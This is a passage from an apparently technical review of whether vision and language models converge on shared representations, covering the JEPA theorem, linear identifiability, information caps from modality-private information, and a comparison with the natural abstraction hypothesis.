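The first term pulls the context's vector towards the vector of the next token, and the second prevents collapse. Balestriero and LeCun therefore describe next-token prediction as a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a text and its continuation. Because both parts share the author's wording and style, Balestriero and LeCun expect language models to represent these features and, as a result, less of the scene the text describes.

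The formula is exact, but they acknowledge that the expectation is a heuristic. Next-token prediction uses separate vectors for contexts and tokens and doesn't whiten them. Predicting the next word also requires information about wording and style.

As noted earlier, next-token prediction fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved such a result for a large family of predictive models. Suppose two models assign the same next-token probabilities. Then for any tokens $u$ and $v$,

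$$\langle h(c),\, w_v - w_u \rangle = \log \frac{p(v \mid c)}{p(u \mid c)} = \langle h'(c),\, w'_v - w'_u \rangle$$

Given $k$ such equations, if the differences between token vectors are linearly independent in both models, then $h'(c) = A\,h(c)$ for a single invertible matrix $A$. This helps explain why linear maps between language models work. The result requires both models to make the same predictions from the same inputs, so it doesn't apply between an image model and a text model.

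### Training runs on the same captions

The first experiments used 29,000 Flickr photographs with five captions each. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same 33-million-parameter text network in several ways, without giving it any images. They took good views from different captions of the same photograph and bad views from parts of a single caption. The table shows mutual k-NN scores at k = 10 on 1,000 test pairs, where chance is 0.01.

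| Training of the text model | Score with DINOv2 | Score with an image JEPA trained on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.232 | 0.062 |
| Bad views | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.122 | 0.042 |
| Next-token prediction on two captions of one photograph | 0.132 | 0.043 |

The captions, the size of the text network and the image models were the same in every row. The last row shows that next-token prediction gains little from having matching captions side by side. However, a good-view sample drew on all five captions, while a next-token sample contained only one or two, and the researchers tuned the settings only for good views. These differences probably don't explain a gap this large, since the next-token model began to overfit well before training ended.

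The image models in these runs learned from crops, which are bad views. Video clips with several captions provided good views for both images and text, since models could learn from different frames and different captions of the same clip. The score was 0.067 with good views for both, 0.059 for text only, 0.043 for images only and 0.039 for neither. However, DINOv2, which also learned from crops, agreed more with an image model trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on frames (0.132). This fits the theorem, which requires models to share the same pairs.

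### A small text model against large language models

For the larger runs, each web image came with its alt-text (the short description on its web page) and two captions written by a vision-language model. The researchers compared text models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items from the 2024 study.

| Text model | Parameters | Score with DINOv2 | Score with CLIP's largest image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
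| Good views | 109 million | 0.184 | 0.230 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 | 0.146 |
| Bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 | 0.206 |

The good-view model was trained on 116 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the two large language models were trained on. Its score with DINOv2 is the average of three runs. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the term that prevents collapse, scored only 0.121. The researchers chose the lower weight for the remaining runs after seeing this result, so they selected the setting partly by its test score. The average of all four runs is 0.168, still above the large language models' scores.

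The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples rests on a score of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, against 0.111 for next-token prediction after 900 million. The ratio is rough because the researchers scored no earlier checkpoint of the next-token model, which may have reached that level sooner. Each good-view sample also contained three texts, so the ratio in tokens is only 14. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* adds that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repeated data. In a cleaner comparison, the 33-million-parameter network was trained on 21.6 million samples under each method, and good views scored 0.108 against 0.071 for next-token prediction.

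The texts themselves are a bigger problem. The model that wrote the captions viewed the images through CLIP, so its captions carry knowledge from training on images and text together. Runs with the smaller network and 50 million images show how much this matters:

| Texts for each image | Good views | Bad views |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two machine-written captions | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two machine-written captions | 0.096 | 0.092 |

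Good views barely helped on this benchmark when both texts were machine-written captions. The large gain appeared only when a pair could combine an alt-text with a description of the picture. Wikipedia captions resemble alt-texts, so the text model probably learned from such pairs what the things named in these captions look like. On about 2 million images, the researchers replaced the machine-written captions with paraphrases that a language model wrote from the alt-text alone. Good views then scored 0.060, against 0.055 for bad views of the alt-text alone. The lead over 72-billion-parameter models therefore depends on visual knowledge that the captioner supplied. In a different test, retrieving the caption of a Flickr photograph, good views clearly helped with all these texts.

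That retrieval test also produced a scaling law. After fitting a rotation, the share of photographs whose own caption came first was approximately

$$R = a + d \log M + b \log\!\left(1 + \frac{q^{\alpha} M^{\beta} N^{\gamma}}{c}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of training samples, $N$ the number of distinct images and $q$ the share of samples with good views. The researchers fitted the other constants to 45 runs and then predicted 85 new ones before training them. The typical error was 0.009, about the difference between two runs with the same settings. At 320 million samples, four times the longest run in the fit, the law predicted 0.455 for good views, but the result was 0.418. More data helped both methods. Between 5 and 80 million samples, retrieval rose from 0.292 to 0.409 with good views and from 0.221 to 0.310 with bad ones.

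### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Captions leave out part of the scene, and most of the image models learned from cropped images.

The theorem needs pairs of different but related states, which perfect good views would never produce. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* identifies this problem. With perfect good views, both correlations in the weather example would be 1, so one model could separate sunshine from the rest, another could separate rain from wind, and both would have a perfect loss with nothing in common.

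Incomplete captions may provide these links. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, so it connects their other captions to each other. If this is why the training works, the training relies on omissions that the theorem rules out. In that case, images and text will share a table of pairs only if both lose similar distinctions between scenes.

The experiments also replaced whitening with a term that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The theorem assumes a unique solution when this term is used, but Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructed examples without one. The simplest has two scenes with two observations each. A model that represents only the scene produces at most two distinct values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Spreading the observations over four values lowers the loss from at least 0.418 to below 0.369. Every best solution therefore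 keeps some detail that the scene doesn't determine, and some of these solutions are not rotations of each other. Xu designed the examples to allow a proof, so they don't show how often this happens with real data.

A rotation works well in practice. Balestriero and LeCun built a captioner that rotates an image's vector into the text model's space and decodes it into a sentence. They fitted the rotation on Flickr photographs and tested it on COCO, where it scored 0.80 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better on Flickr but scored only 0.64 on COCO. This suggests that the two representations differ by something close to a rotation, at least in the directions that matter for captions.

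### Stochastic gradient descent in linear networks

Convergence can also come from the training algorithm. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks in which trained matrices sit between two fixed matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks receive the same examples and labels, but one receives each example $x$ as $Z_A x$ and the other as $Z_B x$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are invertible matrices. The networks can also differ in depth and width.

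As in the two-layer network that Braun and colleagues analysed, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well, and most have different kernels. SGD updates the weights in steps of finite size, using small random batches. To a first approximation, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Among equally good solutions, SGD therefore favours those with small gradients. A layer's gradient depends on the size of the representation entering it and on the size of the error signal coming back, and reducing one increases the other. The balance between them turns out not to depend on $Z_A$, $Z_B$ or the fixed matrices. All hidden layers of both networks end up with the same kernel, up to scale.

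This result no longer holds with weight decay. Suppose the second network receives the first input multiplied by nine. In a simple two-layer case with weight decay and no SGD noise, the first coordinate of its hidden representation is three times as large as in the first network. Weight decay can thus select a unique kernel for each dataset, but different kernels for different views of the same data. Balestriero and LeCun's Flickr runs used weight decay, as modern training commonly does.

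The shared labels are an even stronger restriction, because an image classifier and a language model predict different outputs. Multiplying one network's labels by an invertible matrix is enough to break the match, and so is giving each network features that the other lacks.

Ziyin and Chuang argue that none of Huh and colleagues' three reasons explains this convergence, since all the competing solutions compute the same function. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which states the original theorem, attributes the convergence to the irreversibility of SGD.

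The three results require different things to be the same across models:

| Result | What the models must share | How far their representations can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | Inputs and predicted probabilities | An invertible linear map |
| Ziyin and Chuang | Labels, and inputs related by an invertible matrix | A rotation and a change of scale |
| Balestriero and LeCun | The distribution of pairs over states | A rotation |

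### Pairs, scale and capability

The JEPA theorem supports the platonic hypothesis for models that learn from suitable pairs, but it weakens the claim that scale alone drives convergence. In the proof, size matters only because a network must be large enough to reach the best solution, as in the capacity argument. Two models trained on different pairs can end up with different representations, even with perfect training on unlimited data.

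The experiments also weaken the link between alignment and capability. A 109-million-parameter encoder aligns with vision models better than Qwen2.5-72B does, but nobody would expect it to answer questions as well. In a small simulation by Xu, when the next token depended partly on details outside the scene, a JEPA matched the scene more closely than a next-token model but predicted the token much worse, with a loss of 0.67 against 0.39. A text model scores higher on alignment with vision if it ignores wording, but a language model has to track wording to predict the next token.

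Good views also require someone to know which texts describe the same scene. People wrote the five Flickr captions while looking at the same photograph, so grouping the captions gives a text model information about images, even though it never processes one. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about models that converge without this help. In the Qwen2.5 family of ordinary language models, the score with DINOv2 rises from 0.102 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.154 at 72 billion, although not at every step. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that large amounts of text gradually connect descriptions of the same scene through shared continuations, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

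## Information that only one modality carries

The PMI derivation and the JEPA theorem both assume that every observation identifies the event behind it, but real images and texts often don't. Huh and colleagues give two counterexamples to their own hypothesis. Words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" (suggested by an anonymous reviewer). They concede that two models can't converge to the same representation if one has access to information that the other lacks.

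Less extreme cases are common. A caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, but it can also give facts the photograph may not reveal, such as the year or the owner of a building.

### The information cap

Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of their claim. Models converge to the same representation if their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, alignment rises only to a cap, which depends on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between the inputs:

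$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes with caption $y$. Mutual information is the average PMI of an image and its own caption, in bits.

This amendment makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. A low alignment score could mean that two models are not converging, or that they have already reached their cap. Telling these apart requires knowing the cap for a given set of images and captions, but Huh and colleagues give no formula for converting bits into a similarity score.

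### One word for two events

The weather example illustrates such a cap if writers again call both rain and wind "bad weather", while pictures distinguish the two. This term has a probability of 0.6. Its probability of co-occurring with itself is the sum of the four entries for rain and wind, 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.50, so its PMI with itself is log(0.50/0.36) = 0.329.

| PMI in the text | Bad weather | Sunshine |
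|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 0.329 | −0.875 |
| Sunshine | −0.875 | 0.629 |

The PMI with sunshine is still −0.875, because rain and wind already had the same PMI with sunshine. In the vision model, rain is 0.90 from wind and 1.70 from sunshine. In the language model, rain and wind are at the same point, 1.65 from sunshine. The language model keeps the contrast with sunshine almost unchanged but loses the distinction between rain and wind, which no amount of training on this text can restore.

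Two models' representations can therefore match on broad distinctions but differ on finer ones. The vision model and the language model both separate bad weather from sunshine. In the vision model, the closest neighbours of a rainy picture are other rainy pictures, but the language model cannot separate the captions of rainy pictures from those of windy ones.

The example also shows why a cap in bits doesn't translate directly into a cap on the score. The table gives the linear CKA between two perfectly trained models when the gallery contains events in proportion to how often they occur.

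| Events that share a word | Information the text carries about the picture | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 bits | 1 |
| Rain and wind | 0.97 bits | 0.98 |
| Rain and sunshine | 0.88 bits | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ by less than a tenth of a bit, yet one score is more than twice the other. Losing a distinction between events that were already close together barely changes CKA. Words usually group similar things, so captions can omit a great deal and still preserve the broad layout.

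### Longer captions

Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test of the cap using the Densely Captioned Images dataset, whose pictures come with very detailed descriptions. They instructed a version of LLaMA 3 to summarise each description to several target lengths, keeping as much of the important visual information as possible. The alignment scores, averaged across their vision and language models, rose as the captions became longer. The paper reports these scores only in a plot.

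The pictures and models were the same at every length, so the captions must have caused the increase. This supports the idea that missing information limits alignment. But longer captions also give a language model more tokens to average, which might produce a steadier vector even without new information. Adding sentences that repeat what a caption already contains would separate the two effects.

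Herbst and colleagues likewise got lower scores when they shortened the DOCCI captions, but neither test shows how much of the remaining gap comes from missing information.

### Shared and private features

Nobody knows exactly how much information a photograph shares with its caption. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, avoided this problem by building artificial data from random bits. Each example has two inputs, which stand for two modalities:

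$$x_1 = [x_r,\, x_{u_1}], \qquad x_2 = \phi([x_r,\, x_{u_2}])$$

Both inputs contain the shared bits $x_r$, and each also has private bits. A neural network $\phi$ scrambles the second input. The researchers assume that $\phi$ loses no information, so the second modality can look very different from the first without containing less information.

A label depends on eight of the bits. The researchers varied $U$, the number of these eight that are private, from 0 to 8. They trained one network on each input to predict the label, varying the second network's depth from 1 to 10 layers, and compared the networks using CKA. All the networks had 12 neurons per layer, so differences in width could not affect the scores.

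The highest alignment any pair reached fell as $U$ rose. It also fell as $\phi$ became deeper, even though the scrambling removed no information. Deeper networks could make up for this and reach higher alignment when there were few private bits, as the capacity part of the cap predicts, but they no longer reliably did so when there were many.

When the label depended only on shared bits, networks that performed better were also more aligned. This correlation weakened towards zero as $U$ rose, and above $U = 3$ it was negative in some runs. Deeper networks still performed better at every level of $U$, so at high $U$ performance improved with depth without a matching rise in alignment.

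A smaller case shows why. Suppose two networks receive different inputs, each with one shared bit and one private bit, and the label is 1 if either private bit is 1. The shared bit is useless for this task. If a network's private bit is 1, the label is certainly 1, and if it is 0, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each network can do no better than output these probabilities. Since the private bits are independent, two networks that keep only what they need would have nothing in common, although both perform as well as their inputs allow.

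*To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025) reuses this experiment's design and describes it as having eight shared and four private features per input. If these numbers stay fixed, the experiment changes only the label, and the two inputs always share the same amount of information. Alignment then falls because the task rewards the networks for keeping different parts of their inputs. The mutual information between the inputs is at most an upper limit on alignment, and training can leave models far below it.

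### Tests on real data

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also repeated the 2024 caption experiment after deleting a share of the characters in each caption and replacing a share of each picture's pixels with noise. The highest alignment fell as the damage increased. With 5% damage, better language models were still more aligned with DINOv2, but at 25% and 45% this correlation disappeared.

However, deleting letters from a caption is a poor substitute for adding private information, because it removes information that the caption shared with the picture and adds nothing useful to either. The ranking of the language models also changed, with small BLOOM models ahead of all the others. The performance score therefore seems to measure how well a model copes with garbled text, which has little to do with its general capability.

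Better evidence comes from five datasets in which two or three modalities are used for the same task. For each modality, the researchers trained 30 small transformers with different depths and random starts, then measured how performance correlated with alignment to the best model of another modality.

| Dataset | Task | Correlations between alignment and performance |
|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | Recognising written and spoken digits | 0.94 to 0.97 |
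| MUStARD | Detecting sarcasm | 0.01 to 0.53 |
| UR-FUNNY | Detecting humour | −0.38 to 0.35 |
| MOSI | Judging sentiment | −0.37 to 0.29 |
| MOSEI | Judging sentiment | −0.37 to −0.15 |

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues attribute the pattern to private information, meaning information that only one modality carries. A picture of a seven and a recording of the word "seven" both identify the digit, but judging sentiment often depends on the words themselves.

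Estimates by Fang and colleagues allow a partial check. They divide the information that two modalities provide about a label $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is the information that both modalities contain, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information that only the first or only the second contains, and the synergy $S$ is the information that appears only when the two are combined. For video and text in MOSEI, the largest part is private to the text (0.163, against 0.123 for shared information), as the explanation requires. In MUStARD, hardly any information is private (0.02 and 0.01), so private information can't explain the weak correlations there. The synergy is large (0.34), which makes sense for sarcasm because it often lies in a mismatch between words and expression.

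The estimates for AV-MNIST fit even less well, with 0.97 private to the images and only 0.17 shared. This may be because Tjandrasuwita and colleagues used clean images and recordings, which researchers usually degrade to make the task harder.

### Absent, discarded or arranged differently

A gap between a vision model and a language model can have three causes:

- **The information is absent from one input.** The caption doesn't mention that the dog is lying down.
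- **Training discards it.** The caption mentions the dog's posture, but the language model's vector no longer contains it.
- **The models arrange it differently.** Both vectors contain the dog's breed and posture, but the vision model places dogs with the same posture together, while the language model groups them by breed.

Only the first case is a limit on the data. The second depends on the training task and the model's capacity. In the third, neither model lacks information, and a suitable map could turn one representation into the other, but their kernels still differ.

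The caption-density test varies the first cause but doesn't show how much the other two contribute. The artificial data mostly demonstrate the second. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered its alignment with language models, and this is probably also an example of the second cause, since the pictures and captions stayed the same. Herbst and colleagues suggest that low-variance directions contain mainly noise or information specific to one modality, but removing them doesn't show which of the three causes made them differ.

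Koepke and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of missing information from the effect of models arranging information differently. They found that agreement between vision and language models stops rising once captions reach about 250 words, which suggests that missing information is not the whole problem. On the original Wikipedia pictures, the RSA score between vision and language models rose only from 0.48 to 0.64 as the captions grew longer, while pairs of language models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 at every length. On ImageNet, six language models also agreed closely about the order of pictures within a class, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining gap to a difference in how vision and language models arrange information.

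The plateau has other possible explanations, however. Gemini may leave out the same kinds of detail, such as each object's exact position, at any length. Because the language models have similar designs and training, they could also all discard the same details and still agree with each other.

A more direct test would try to predict the vision model's fine distinctions from the text, using pictures left out of the training.

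| Predicting from the language model's vectors | Predicting from the full caption | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Different arrangement |
| Fails | Works | Discarded information |
| Fails | Fails | Absent information |

The predictor would have to be flexible, because a linear one might miss information that the vectors encode nonlinearly. Koepke and colleagues propose a related test for missing information, in which one model turns an image into text and another tries to reconstruct the image from that text alone.

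### Can a better model be less aligned?

If private information is useful, a model can improve by learning it and become less aligned as a result. Suppose a vision model and a language model have the same centred kernel $S$, for a CKA of 1. The vision model then also learns about lighting, which no caption mentions, and this adds an uncorrelated part $A$ to its kernel. The score becomes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert S \rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert S \rVert_F^2 + \lVert A \rVert_F^2}}$$

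If $A$ is as large as $S$, the score falls to 0.71, even though the vision model has only gained information about the world. The score can also fall when a language model learns about law or grammar. So Claim 2, that similarity rises with capability, should hold best while models are still learning what their modalities share.

Huh and colleagues point out that the cap may not matter much in practice. CLIP's training rewards it only for capturing what images and captions have in common, yet it does well on many purely visual tasks. Much of the useful information in a picture is apparently also in its caption, at least for the tasks researchers usually use to test vision models.

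Fang and colleagues tested the effect of alignment directly by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two networks' vectors for matching inputs together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ forces more alignment. On the artificial data with six or eight shared bits in the label, performance rose with $\lambda$ and then levelled off. Across the datasets, the best $\lambda$ depended on how much information the modalities shared. Alignment can therefore improve performance when the task relies mainly on shared information, but more alignment is not always better. The extra term also lets each network learn from the other's input, so the gains don't show that separately trained networks would benefit from becoming more alike.

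Private information could also explain why alignment with DINOv2 levels off among recent language models. Much of their progress has been in mathematics and reasoning, which pictures rarely show. To test this, researchers could find the part of each language model's vectors that can be predicted from images, then measure its alignment with vision models on new items. If alignment keeps rising for that part but not for the full vectors, newer models are still converging on what images and text share.

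## Comparison with the natural abstraction hypothesis

Private details can keep two models' kernels apart even if both models have the concept of a dog. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts themselves. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in 2021, three years before the platonic hypothesis. It combines three claims:

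1. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything that matters far away from it.
2. Many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.
3. Ordinary human concepts, such as trees and cars, are among them.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the first claim with a rotating gear. Any small patch of the gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear turns, but the jiggling of one atom gives no information about a distant patch. Likewise, a mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each of the cat's hairs, which doesn't affect the mouse in any way it could predict. If noise erases most details over a distance, minds with quite different goals will need much the same summaries.

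### Why alignment researchers care

People care about families, animals and music rather than arrangements of particles. To give an AI system a goal involving such things, engineers need it to share our concepts. If capable systems learn human concepts by default, it should also be easier to work out what their internal states represent. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that, in an especially fortunate case, human values would themselves be natural abstractions, and even crude alignment methods might work. If AI concepts differ from ours, researchers may first have to find ways to make systems use human ones.

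A near match could be risky too. The LessWrong post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) warns that an AI system's idea of goodness might agree with ours in nearly every ordinary case but diverge from it under strong optimisation.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known, and redundancy requires each part alone to determine $\Lambda$:

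$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

$H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after observing $X_1$. Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. For example, two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can learn it from either chunk. Once we know the temperature, we can infer almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of the other.

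A coin of unknown bias shows how well a latent can do. Suppose someone flips it 1,000 times, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the first and last 500 flips. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either half also estimates the bias with a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

so redundancy holds approximately. If every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, one half provides about 3.9 bits of information about it, and both halves together provide 4.4. The missing half bit does not shrink with more flips, because the full sample always gives an estimate about 1.4 times as precise as half of it does. It does become a smaller share of the total.

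The two conditions pull in opposite directions. Mediation requires the latent to contain everything the parts share, while redundancy forbids anything that only one part reveals. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier post, gives two cases that fail:

- **Two flips.** The bias still makes the flips independent, but a single flip says very little about it, so no good natural latent exists.
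- **The exact number of heads.** If all 1,000 flips contain 620 heads and the first half contains 300, the second half must contain 320. Knowing the total therefore makes the halves dependent, although the total is an excellent estimate of the bias.

### Translating latents between agents

The main theorem is that if a latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and a latent $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

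For discrete variables, the proof is short. Fix the value of $\Lambda$, and let $p$ be the probability that $\Lambda'$ has the value $v$. The two functions always agree, so both return $v$ with probability $p$. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so both return $v$ with probability $p \times p$. Therefore

$$p = p^2$$

and $p$ is either 0 or 1. Once $\Lambda$ is fixed, there is nothing left to learn about $\Lambda'$.

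Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them differently. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

They also prove the converse. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because once he knows one part, nothing in it remains uncertain, and the two parts are trivially independent. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. So under these assumptions, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate.

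The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty left after translation is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits.

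The 2023 version had a weaker guarantee because it required only that the two parts give the same information about the latent, which allows irrelevant additions. *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day would also qualify. If two agents added different irrelevant facts, neither latent would be a function of the other. The 2025 version rules out such additions because coin flips do not determine rainfall.

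Neither version shows that agents will learn natural latents. If Bob memorises all the flips in one half, Alice's latent is approximately a function of his, but he may not have worked out the bias.

### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the research in March 2023 and found large gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis. Wentworth replied in the comments and accepted most of their points.

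Their most important objection is that information theory does not account for how a mind stores information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores an encrypted version of Alice's concept, the two versions contain the same information, but nobody without the key could translate between them. Wentworth agreed and said that this problem had become the main focus of his work. The 2025 theorem does not resolve it, since the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it.

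A second objection is that whether information is redundant depends on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. One can infer the side from the position of either particle, so this information is redundant. But one can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. One cannot infer the side from the distance, so the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics acts locally, which favours parts that are close together in space and time and rules out variables that mix distant places. The critics were not convinced, because physicists routinely use the centre of mass, which can depend on many particles. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

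Several early results also applied only at infinite distance. The telephone theorem, for example, describes which information survives an endless chain of variables. A gear's rotation matters to someone nearby but not to someone in another galaxy, so it would not survive. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and the later theorems partly address it by giving finite error bounds.

The critics found no theorem or major experiment showing that learning systems acquire natural abstractions. Wentworth mentioned only fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In a later review of the post, one of its authors stood by the criticisms.

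### How the two hypotheses differ

| | Platonic representation hypothesis | Natural abstraction hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What converges | Similarities between inputs, as measured by the kernel | Latent variables, in whatever form a mind stores them |
| Main cause | Broad tasks, large networks and a preference for simplicity | An environment in which few details matter at a distance |
| Which minds | Neural networks, increasingly as they become more capable | Many kinds of mind, including people |
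| Evidence against it | Capable models with equally informative inputs stop becoming more alike | Capable minds predict the same things using concepts that do not translate |

The two hypotheses propose overlapping causes of convergence. Huh and colleagues also appeal to the environment, since they expect models to approach a representation of the events behind the data. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two pressures on learners. A system that can pass on only a little information should favour the smallest latent that satisfies mediation. A system with unreliable inputs should favour information it can recover from several of them. A natural latent meets both needs. These arguments are informal, and neither follows from the theorem.

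Both hypotheses also have a qualification that makes them hard to refute. The platonic hypothesis has the information cap, and under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a mind may lack a human concept because it has never needed it, just as someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a more testable version, in which a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant, unless the abstraction is too complex for it. An AI system that had plenty of experience with snow and predicted it well, but had no recognisable concept of it, would then count against the hypothesis.

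### Neither hypothesis implies the other

Two models can have identical kernels even where no natural latent exists. Suppose each model represents two flips of a coin as two numbers, 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Their kernels are identical, so their CKA is 1, but two flips have no good natural latent. A kernel compares whole inputs, such as one photograph with another, while the two conditions for a natural latent concern the parts of a single situation, so no similarity score tests whether a variable makes those parts independent.

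Kernels also cannot identify individual concepts. One model might store a gear's speed and temperature as two separate numbers, while another stores two mixtures of them. If the mixtures are a rotation of the original numbers, the two models have the same kernel. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's breakdown of the natural abstraction hypothesis, speed and temperature count as concepts, but arbitrary mixtures of the two do not.

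Conversely, two minds can share a latent perfectly but arrange it differently. For example, two models might both encode the biases of three coins, but one stores each bias $b$ directly and the other stores its log odds, $\log\frac{b}{1-b}$.

| Coin | Bias | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| C | 0.99 | 4.60 |

Each number can be computed from the other, so the models have the same information. But B's nearest neighbour is C in the first model and A in the second, so even mutual k-NN, which ignores distances, would register a disagreement. Unlike natural latents, the PMI kernel specifies how far apart any two events should be.

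The two kinds of result could therefore complement each other, and an alignment researcher would want both. The theorem on natural latents shows when a translation must exist, but not how complicated it is. If two models' kernels match, there is a simple translation between their representations, namely a rotation, but it may not carry over anything a person would recognise as a concept.

### What coarse agreement supports

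Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Chan, Lang and Jenner had earlier described the evidence from neural networks as mixed. Vision networks often develop similar features, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, could learn different representations of a simple mathematical task.

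Vision and language models match better on broad categories than on fine detail, which is more of a problem for the platonic hypothesis than for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two models can both have the concept of a car and still differ on which of a million cars looks most like a particular Volvo. The falling scores in very large galleries are therefore weak evidence about whether models share concepts.

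The agreement between models supports the redundancy condition for natural abstractions more than the mediation condition. Let $X_1$ be a photograph and $X_2$ its caption. If a vision model and a language model both group dogs together, the category "dog" can be recovered from either part, as redundancy requires. But "dog" alone does not satisfy mediation, because among pictures of dogs, a caption that mentions a beach still makes sand in the photograph more likely. A latent that included the breed, posture and setting would come closer to making the photograph and caption conditionally independent. It would also have to be recoverable from both, and the evidence that models agree is weakest at that level of detail.

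Captions are also a poor test of what matters at a distance, because a person chose what to mention about the photograph. Two segments of the same video, some time apart, would be a better test. Researchers could look for a variable that can be inferred from either segment and that makes the two nearly independent once it is known, then check whether separately trained models represent it. None of the similarity surveys did this.

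*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the platonic hypothesis the "academic relative" of natural abstractions and argues that much of the evidence for both has a more modest explanation. Neural networks might share concepts because they have similar data, objectives and designs, and might lose the resemblance if one of these changes. Sharks and dolphins likewise evolved similar bodies because they face similar demands, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

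The post's main example is image classifiers. They usually agree with people about what a photograph shows, but a barely visible change can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once, and these were much harder to fool. The changes that still fooled them also made sense to people. One that turned an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, added green skin and spikes. The classifiers' human-like concepts therefore depended on a design choice as well as on the photographs.

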